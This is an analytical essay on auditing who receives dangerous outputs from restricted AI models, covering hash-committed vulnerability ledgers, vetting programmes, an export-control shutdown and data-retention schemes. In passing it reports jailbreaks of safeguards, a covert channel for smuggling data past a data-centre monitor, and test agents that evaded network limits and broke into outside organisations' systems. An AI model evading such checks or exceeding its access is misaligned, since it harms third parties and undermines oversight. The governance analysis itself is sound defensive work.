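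*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that goes further by recording what AI agents tell each other to do. Each message carries its author's signature and the hashes of the earlier messages it responds to. The system also keeps delivery receipts and seals the whole record with a Merkle root at regular intervals. Du and Chen tested it on groups of language models solving school maths problems and on incidents based on public records of robot accidents. They have not applied it to disclosures, where the senders and recipients are mostly people using email.

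Citations would still be useful between organisations that keep separate logs. For example, the agency's own log might record that it forwarded the report to the contractor, citing the developer's entry 214. If the developer has no entry 214, or its entry 214 describes something else, anyone who compares the logs will find the discrepancy. The two organisations would not need to share a system, only a way of referring to each other's entries.

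### What Anthropic's hash commitments prove

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published hashes of flaws and exploits that it could not yet safely describe. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 hashes, including ones for web browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and several ways to take over a computer. Anthropic promised to release the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

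A hash published in this way is called a *commitment*. Once Anthropic releases a document, a matching hash proves that the company had it on 7 April. Until then, the hash proves almost nothing about the file's contents, and Carlini and colleagues say that the files "could be empty". Even after the release, a matching hash does not show whether the model found the flaw without human help or who else had a copy.

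A company could abuse commitments by publishing a hundred hashes and releasing only the documents that made it look good. To prevent this, Anthropic's rule for its later ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November, is that it never removes a hash and marks any entry that turns out to be wrong as withdrawn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736 around the end of August. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but readers can check his count against the ledger.

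The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date it calculated or published the hash. Garrity found that the company had so far filled the ledger in only two large batches, so the date it gave for revealing a finding was not always the day the finding appeared. Accurate dates matter when two parties find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. To show that it already knew about one of these when the patch came out, Anthropic would need a copy of the hash that an outsider had saved before that day.

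A dissemination log may not need a tree. The ledger's 7,349 hashes take up about half a megabyte, so a reader can save the whole list each month and check that last month's hashes are still there. A developer could publish one hash per disclosure in the same way. Trees become worthwhile for usage logs, which can have millions of entries. A published list reveals how many disclosures the developer made and roughly when, but a developer that wants to hide this could publish only a daily root.

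### Disclosures that nobody logged

All of these methods protect only entries that were logged. If the researcher who sent the exploit to a friend never logs the transfer, the proofs will still verify and the witnesses will still sign the log.

Anthropic's ledger had a small, probably innocent gap of this kind. In June, Garrity (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026) noticed that it omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system the company had already announced. He could spot the omission only because he knew about the flaw from another source. By November, Anthropic was listing it among the program's published flaws.

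Website certificates are meant to be useless unless they are logged. A log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject certificates that no log has recorded. This gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. An exploit, however, works equally well whether or not anyone logged it.

A restricted capability is more like a certificate, because the developer's servers can refuse any account whose grant is not recorded in the log. An outsider would have to trust that the servers enforce this and that there is no other way in, such as an employee's test account. Even so, this is a much stronger guarantee than anything available for emailed reports, and developers should adopt it for their trusted access programmes.

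Signed receipts can help reveal emailed reports that are missing from the log. The developer gives each recipient a signed receipt that includes the file's hash, and the recipient signs one in return. If the developer leaves the disclosure out of its log, the recipient can prove the omission by producing the developer's signed receipt. This works only if both sides keep their signing keys safe and the recipient has a reason to come forward. The vendor would probably come forward if the developer blamed it for the leak, but the researcher's friend would not, because neither the friend nor the researcher wanted a record.

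Du and Chen claim that their record makes completeness checkable, but they assume that everything the agents tell each other goes through the recorded channel. Applied to people, this assumption would mean that nobody at the developer ever communicates by private phone. Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who works only from the record cannot see influence outside it.

Another approach is to have someone other than the operator record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every connection between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the data going in and out and send only the hashes to an outside verifier. The operator would have to store the data, and the verifier could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. If the operator had deleted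 or altered that data, it could not produce data that matched the hash.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They point out that similar components already handle traffic at full speed elsewhere, so closing the gap may mainly take engineering work.

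The assumptions are harder to satisfy. Inspectors would have to monitor the building closely enough to rule out any other connection. A dishonest operator could also hide information in small variations in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits per second this way. They are mainly concerned with large secrets such as a model's weights, which would take days to send at that rate, but a five-kilobyte exploit would take only a thousandth of a second.

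The device would also miss outputs that recipients pass on outside the data centre. In the hospital case, it would have recorded the exploit leaving the data centre on 2 March as an ordinary answer to a researcher who was entitled to ask for it. If the researcher then emailed the exploit to a friend from a laptop, the email would not have passed through the device. A developer could also capture traffic at its mail servers, but that would not detect a researcher photographing a screen.

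So the auditor has to look for disclosures in evidence the log's keeper did not write, for instance by sampling outgoing mail and checking each message against the log.

### Protecting the log itself

A thief can use a good dissemination log to find dangerous material. Anyone who stole the developer's log in April would learn that three organisations had a working exploit for hospital software, that there was no patch, and that Osei was the person to target at the agency.

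The easiest precaution is to keep the exploit out of the log. Entry 214 needs only the file's hash, and the file can stay in a more secure system. The developer must not lose the file, though, because the hash alone is not enough for an investigator to determine what the agency received.

Hashing the entries themselves takes more care. Suppose the developer publishes a hash of each entry, and an attacker suspects that the developer told the agency about a flaw on 2 April. The date, agency and purpose are easy to guess, so the attacker could hash likely combinations until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Anthropic has less need to do this for its ledger of flaws, because each record contains a detailed technical description that an outsider could hardly guess.

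The company also reveals its entries in stages. Before it notifies a project's maintainers, it publishes only the hash and the commitment date. Once it has sent the report, it adds the severity, the status and the date of discovery. It names the project only when the disclosure window closes. A developer could reveal recipients in the same way, naming the vendor after the patch but perhaps never naming individual analysts.

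Splitting the log limits the damage from any single theft. One system could record each item and date with a code number for the recipient, while another, run by different staff, links the codes to names. A thief would then need to break into both to learn who received what. Investigators would also need records from both, which could delay them. When the exploit appeared on the forum on 21 April, the developer would have wanted all three names within minutes. The developer should decide in advance who can combine the records in an emergency, and practise doing it.

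Most users of the log do not need to read all of it. A researcher who records a disclosure only needs to add an entry. An investigator can search for one report at a time, and the system can record each search and the reason for it, much as the FBI's criminal-history system does. The developer can also show the vendor the vendor's own entry and use an inclusion proof to prove that the entry is in the log, without revealing that the agency had a copy.

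The developer can still delete sensitive text from a tamper-evident log. If it no longer needs Osei's name, it can erase the text of entry 214 and keep the hash, and every proof for the other entries will still work. Anthropic has a similar rule for published findings that it later retracts in full. It withholds the report but leaves the hash in the ledger.

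## What do developers know about who uses their restricted models?

The sample entry for account 417 listed five named engineers at the vendor, each with a separate login. In practice, developers usually know less. Anthropic and OpenAI both check the organisation and the person who fills in the application, then largely let the organisation decide which of its staff may log in. Their records are therefore more reliable for identifying which organisation had access to a restricted capability than which person used it.

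### Who has had access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic named twelve launch partners for Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It listed their sectors, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, but did not name any of them. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity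 agency, also received access. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the total at more than 200 companies and governments. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

An outsider could use these announcements and reports to name 13 of the roughly 200 recipients. Anthropic has a decent reason for not naming the rest, because a full list would tell thieves which companies have logins worth stealing. But if an attack used an exploit that looked like the model's output, outsiders could not draw up a list of organisations to ask about it.

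The group of recipients has since grown. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview on 9 June and went first to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product in August. On 6 October, it opened the Mythos models to anyone who passes its Cyber Verification Program and announced that Glasswing's members would move to that programme's top tier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is available to vetted security teams and life scientists.

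Access to Mythos now mostly depends on an application process. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can get to know fifty partners through meetings and contracts, but it has to rely on forms and identity checks for a hundred thousand.

### What an applicant has to show

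Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

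Suppose the vendor in the hospital case wants Red Team Access for its testing team. The process would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator of the vendor's Anthropic account applies for the whole organisation. Other employees should not apply separately.
2. The administrator gives the vendor's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.
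3. The vendor sends proof that it has a security programme, such as a current certificate, and evidence of the team's skill, such as a redacted test report. It also gives the team's name, its lead and its approximate headcount.
4. The vendor attests that it has certain security controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices.
5. After approval, the administrator sets up a workspace, a separate area of the vendor's account, and adds up to 75 people.

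Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the photo ID and the selfie. Anthropic can look at them on Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. An investigator could therefore see the administrator's ID only if Persona still had it.

By the end, Anthropic has the name of the team's lead and good evidence that the vendor is a real company and that the administrator is who they claim to be. It may know only the twelfth engineer's email address, which is on the company's domain, and that the administrator added it. The administrator is allowed to add only people from the team named in the application, but the application gives that team's headcount, not a list of names. Anthropic can therefore check the number of seats, but it would struggle to tell whether the person using one is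 a tester or a salesperson.

Individual applicants are easier to identify, since the ID check covers the only person allowed to use the account, but they can get only the lowest tier. This is somewhat reasonable, because an employer can run background checks, control the laptops and discipline someone who breaks the rules. Anthropic still relies on employers to identify most users of the two tiers that can do the most damage. Specialized Access may be an exception, since Anthropic reviews each of those organisations in depth with the US government and may collect more names in the process.

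Specialized Access also has a lower cap, at 25 people per organisation. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members reached that cap, about 5,000 people could use the tier. The number of people with some version of Mythos could be higher, because members keep access to older models under their existing terms.

Defense Access has no default limit on users. On Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, so a company that applies on behalf of its two security engineers also gives access to everyone else on the plan.

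Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules. If an organisation goes over its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Administrators count towards the limit, even if they never run the model. For Defense Access, API keys (long passwords that programs use to log in) must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will not accept them. In Anthropic's own console, the two higher tiers already require an organisation to turn off API keys.

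For other rules, Anthropic relies mainly on what the organisation tells it. An applicant for the higher tiers attests that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outgoing network traffic. These controls would do more than a seat count to keep out an impostor, but Anthropic cannot observe most of them from its servers.

When vetting applicants, developers also have to consider recipients who never log in. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not qualify, including the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to provide access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm could truthfully identify every engineer with a login while running the model for a foreign ministry, and the usage log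 would show only the engineers.

### How OpenAI's programme compares

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, a version that refuses less often for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least. OpenAI showed the difference with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model would not write an exploit for it. The second version wrote one and included a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do that.

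According to OpenAI, a company that wants access fills in a form with details of the organisation, the person submitting it, the company's relationship with OpenAI and its planned use. Individuals verify their own identity online. As with Anthropic's programme, a company then decides which employees to add. When a customer needs to limit access to certain people, OpenAI recommends an internal workspace containing only those users.

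The table compares Anthropic's rules from autumn 2026 with OpenAI's from the period when GPT-5.5 was its main model.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations and individuals |
| Whose details the developer collects | The individual, or the organisation and the administrator who applies | The individual, or the organisation and the person who submits the form |
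| Who adds the other users | The organisation's administrator | The organisation |
| Stronger login | Organisations attest to it for the two higher tiers; Defense Access needs it from 15 December | For the most permissive models, individuals turn on extra account security; organisations can attest to their own |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed |

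Both developers want "phishing-resistant" login, which uses something like a physical security key that does not work on a fake website. This makes it much harder to steal an engineer's login with a deceptive email. It does little to stop an engineer from letting a friend use an unlocked laptop, or from running the friend's request and sending back the answer.

The biology programmes also start with the institution. OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of the organisation or its proposed users, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program covers selected institutions with service agreements and takes their biosafety and security controls into account. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for its Mythos models. Checks like these should turn away a shell company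 that claims to study viruses, but they are much less likely to catch a malicious student in a real virology lab if the lab's administrator has given the student a login.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor on the model's first day and were still using it regularly two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported on them on 21 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they collected information about unreleased models and reportedly acted out of curiosity. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

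Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence at that point that the access had affected its core systems.

The phrasing suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from the report, although the company may have noticed earlier without announcing it. The public found out only because the users talked to a journalist. A group that wanted to write exploits for profit would have had good reason to keep quiet. The case gives little idea of how often outsiders get into restricted models, because those who talk about it are the easiest to discover.

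The contractor worked for Anthropic and may not have been a Glasswing partner. In that case, an investigator who checked only the partners could have missed the company whose access the group was using. A dissemination log needs to cover the developer's suppliers as well as its customers, including which of a supplier's staff can reach the model and from which devices.

Requiring company-controlled devices, as Anthropic now does for customers in its two higher tiers, would make this kind of access harder. Anthropic should hold its contractors to at least the same standard, since they may get access to a model before customers do.

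### Why an account is not a person

Even when every login belongs to an approved customer, the developer may not know who sent a request. One reason is that many customers reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To use the Cyber Verification Program this way, the customer's administrator enters the cloud account's number and completes a setup step to prove control of the account. Anthropic then knows that the account belongs to the verified customer, but the list of employees who can use it may exist only in the customer's settings at the cloud provider.

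Coding tools and other apps built on a model put another company between the developer and the user. Botcrawl, a website that covered OpenAI's programme, reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms because it can see less directly who is using them, in what environment and for what purpose. Anthropic offers its two lower tiers through such platforms, but not Specialized Access.

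Software can also log in by itself. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* covers sign-ins by people, through their company's login system, and by "workloads", which are programs with temporary credentials. Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with these credentials. They are safer because a thief who finds an old one in leaked code can no longer use it, but they identify only the program and not the people it works for.

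In the hospital case, the vendor might have an agent that scans its products every night. If the agent finds the heart-monitor flaw at 3 a.m., the developer's usage log would show the agent's credential and the time, but not which engineer set up the scan or which forty people read the report the next morning. A limit of 75 seats would not restrict the number of readers. The vendor could pass along the name of whoever started each scan and record who opens the reports, but the developer would still be relying on the vendor's records.

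Finally, some people receive a model's outputs without an account. For example, the tools that security companies are building on Mythos 5 give users only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert, and never let them prompt the model. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because users can't ask for an exploit. That seems right, but it makes recipients harder to trace, because Anthropic approves the security company, which then decides who gets the patch. A suggested patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw is, which is useful to an attacker until the vendor installs the patch everywhere.

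Anthropic's rules for managed services, in which a security firm's staff run the model for a client, make it somewhat easier to trace who receives the outputs. The firm's staff must review every deliverable before the client receives it, and an officer of the firm must sign off on the service. The reviewer would be well placed to write the log entry, since they see both the finding and the client's name.

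### The order to cut off foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to sort its users by nationality. The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of those safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of their report. Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious, since less capable models could do the same things.

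Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its statement that day. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person.

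Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had, it later said, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Woodward and Rogoyski also attribute the shutdown to Anthropic's inability to quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones.

The information a developer normally has about its users would not have helped much. A billing address or internet connection suggests where someone is, but the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. A passport shows nationality, but an ordinary American driver's licence generally does not, and Anthropic accepts either for its identity checks. Companies with foreign staff posed another problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that under export law a company may "export" a model by letting a foreign employee in the United States use it, directly or through another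 tool.

Anthropic had no realistic way to cut off fewer Fable 5 users on a Friday evening, because it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 had only a small number of users, all at approved organisations. Anthropic could have asked each organisation to confirm which of its users were American and restored their access within days, but if one organisation had got this wrong, Anthropic might have broken the order. Shutting everyone out at first was reasonable. It is less clear why approved American users had to wait two weeks, although Anthropic was negotiating with the government throughout and may not have wanted to rely on its customers' assurances alone.

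No customer kept either model after the shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the wording of its statement suggests that these included the older Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

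The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic made several promises about security before the Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence. Anthropic's account of the settlement lists earlier government testing of new models, faster warnings about ways past its safeguards, and joint research. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. None of these measures involves checking anyone's nationality, so Anthropic still had no narrower way to comply with the order when it ended.

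The Cyber Verification Program would help only a little if a similar order came today. Anthropic could ask Persona for the IDs of individual users and administrators, some of which would be passports. It would have to ask the employer about everyone else on a 75-person testing team. Anthropic could require administrators to record each new user's nationality, but it would then be collecting sensitive information about thousands of people for an order that might never come.

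It would be better for customers to keep this information, since most employers already have it. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies work out which users, business units and countries had access to the two models, and whether any foreign nationals could reach them indirectly. A developer would then need a contact at each customer who could provide this information within a day. It could cut off the customers that did not reply and leave the others connected.

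## Can records be kept when customers want nothing stored?

The log entry for account 417 referred investigators to the account's usage log for the exploits that the vendor's engineers obtained. Some customers' contracts leave that log almost empty by requiring *zero data retention*, which means the developer deletes the customer's prompts and the model's answers once the model has answered. The developer may still know that account 417 was busy on 14 March, but it cannot tell whether an engineer received an exploit or a contract summary.

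In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering the no-storage setting for its most capable models, and by November it had designed a replacement with its customers. OpenAI kept the setting and added a new kind of monitoring. Both companies now have schemes in which the customer controls the text and the developer receives only an alert, so an investigator has to ask the customer what it received.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

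When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began to require that every prompt and answer for these models be stored for 30 days. A company with zero data retention had to turn on storage in the part of its account where it wanted to use them, but it could keep its old setting for older models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately may block nearly all of them, but it won't show that they belong to one campaign. Anthropic's other examples are spying by governments and data extortion. The document does not mention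 tracing leaks, but the stored text would help with that too.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic says a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This record is close to a dissemination log for the customer's secrets, so if a bank's prompts leaked, it should show which reviewers had seen them. Eligible customers can also get their own access logs, so they do not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's.

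Text from customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock stays with Amazon, and text from those who use it through Google's Agent Platform stays with Google. An investigator who wanted to search all the stored text would need help from at least three companies.

By late November the rule applied to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes exceptions to the 30-day deletion for safety investigations and legal duties. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

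### A leak on day 90

Suppose a developer with a 30-day rule gives the vendor its account, and one of the vendor's engineers uses it to obtain the heart-monitor exploit. The exploit appears on a forum three months later:

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | The model writes the exploit for account 417 |
| 13 April | 30 | The developer deletes the text |
| 12 June | 90 | The exploit appears on a forum |

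The investigator is 60 days too late. The leak in the original hospital case was faster, but it would also have come too late under this rule, because the exploit surfaced 50 days after the model wrote it on 2 March.

The exception for flagged content may not help. An approved tester who asks for an exploit against the company's own product is using the account as intended, so the monitoring software is unlikely to flag the session, even if its transcript turns out to be the most important one months later.

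Thirty days is a reasonable period for catching an attack in progress. Tracing a leak requires keeping records longer, because an exploit stays dangerous until people have installed a patch. A developer could keep the general limit at 30 days but store any session that produced a working exploit until some months after the patch. This would expose much less customer text than a longer limit for everyone.

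The significance of evidence can go unrecognised long after people first see it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July 2026.

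After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, it could have searched only the previous month's tests.

However, these transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests. They contained no customers' work, and Anthropic had not promised anyone that it would delete them, so it could keep and read them for as long as it liked. A bank's conversations might contain equally useful evidence, but keeping them has drawbacks for the bank.

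### Why customers objected

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned companies that the June rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Some customers limited their use of the models in response. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

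The strongest complaints came from regulated industries, where the law often limits who may see a document. Law firms hold clients' privileged papers, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold reports of side effects. A company that lets a new supplier store this material may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies use suppliers to store personal data under certain conditions, so Willing's statement that storing proprietary data in this way violates the GDPR is too sweeping. A company would still have to show that it met those conditions.

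Stored text can also be stolen, and with restricted models this is a problem even for someone who cares only about security. A developer that keeps a month of answers from every approved tester has a collection of working exploits, many of them for unpatched flaws, and a thief could copy them all at once.

A court can also stop a company from deleting stored text. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. A promise to delete text after 30 days therefore protects a customer less than a promise not to store it.

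According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic later wrote in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors did not adopt it too. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues more generally that monitoring each query affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a developer trains a model, and that the law on monitoring queries is less developed than the technology.

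The short storage period and the logs of staff access reduce the chance of a leak, but they do not help a lawyer who must keep the papers from outsiders altogether. A better answer to these objections is to store text only where the danger justifies it. Most companies that use Fable 5 to read contracts or write software have no need for exploits. People who want a restricted capability have to apply for it, and they can accept storage as a condition.

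Court orders can help investigators too. A judge can make a developer preserve the session in which account 417 obtained the exploit, just as with a novelist's chats, as long as the text still exists.

### OpenAI's alternative

On 19 August OpenAI announced it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

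For a customer with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where OpenAI's automated systems analyse it. If they find a problem, the customer gets a full alert, and OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI's staff cannot read the text even after an alert unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal against a suspension. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

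OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it would store the text but the customer would control the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys and could not read the stored text.

Suppose the engineer with account 417 had used an OpenAI model under this system. OpenAI's records might show that the account had triggered a serious cyber alert on 14 March, but not which product the engineer was attacking or what the model wrote. If the request had triggered no alert, OpenAI would not have even the alert record. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the system detects misuse but does not provide a forensic record, and that OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In his view, zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer.

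OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), which does not mention the paper. The system covers eligible businesses but not consumer ChatGPT accounts (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

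### Anthropic's second design

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design it, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November.

The system works like this:

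1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys.
2. Prompts and answers go into that storage, and the developer's side deletes its temporary copies.
3. Anthropic's software scans the stored text from time to time for patterns of misuse.
4. If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case, which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts.
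5. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that each scan takes 15 minutes and that the customer must still keep the text for 30 days. Anthropic receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and all the data stays within its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

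Under this arrangement, the text survives for at least a month, and a customer that wants a longer record can presumably keep its own files for years. Anthropic and the press describe this as keeping zero data retention, but it is quite different for someone tracing a leak, because under ordinary zero data retention the text may not survive anywhere.

While customers waited for the new system, Anthropic offered eligible ones ordinary zero data retention. Its policy page limits this temporary option to the three Fable models, although Willing's headline also includes Mythos. This limit is sensible because the Mythos models have the restricted capabilities, but it is imperfect, since Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a flaw.

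### Who can reconstruct what a recipient received

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that an exploit has leaked and an investigator wants to see the session that produced it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | What the developer sees | Can the investigator recover the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Nobody, unless the customer saves it | The customer, if it saves anything | Results of checks on single requests | Only from the customer's own records |
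| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, Amazon or Google, depending on the route | Whoever stores the text, unless the customer adds its own keys | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Yes, for 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its cloud account | The customer | An alert and metadata | For at least 30 days, if the customer cooperates |
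| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | The customer | The customer | Category and severity of an alert | For as long as the customer keeps the text, if it cooperates |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI, in encrypted form | The customer | Category and severity of an alert | Only if the customer unlocks it |

Whether a customer cooperates depends on who leaked the output. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved logins stolen from business customers. The customer is then a victim and has good reason to share its records. It may also be best placed to investigate, because it can match a transcript to the engineer who was on shift.

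A customer that leaked the exploit itself, as DPtech did with Microsoft's code, has an incentive to delete the transcript. Because it controls the storage and the keys, it could do so and blame a technical fault. In a two-person security firm, the alert might go to the person who caused it. If there was an alert, Anthropic would at least have its own copy. The developer's contract should treat a missing transcript as a reason to end access, since otherwise a guilty customer loses nothing by deleting it.

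Customer storage also makes it harder to find out where an exploit came from. A developer that stores all the answers can search them for the code on the forum. If 200 customers each store their own, the developer has to ask 200 security teams to look, and one of them may be hiding something. The monitoring software already reads the stored text, so the developer could have it look for the leaked code and report only the numbers of any transcripts that contain it. Customers would have to agree to this in advance, but the searches would reveal very little about anyone whose files did not match.

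### Keeping the account, the time and a hash

A developer can delete the text of an answer and still keep some evidence of it. OpenAI defines zero data retention as covering prompts and responses. Willing advises buyers to ask whether it also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals, which suggests that coverage varies.

Suppose the developer keeps only the account, the time and a hash of the text for each answer. When the exploit appears on the forum in June, the developer hashes the file and searches for a match. A match with the record for account 417 at 15:20 on 14 March is strong evidence that the account received exactly that text then, and this evidence remains available after 30 days. It does not prove that the vendor leaked the file, because the vendor may have shared it with someone else who did.

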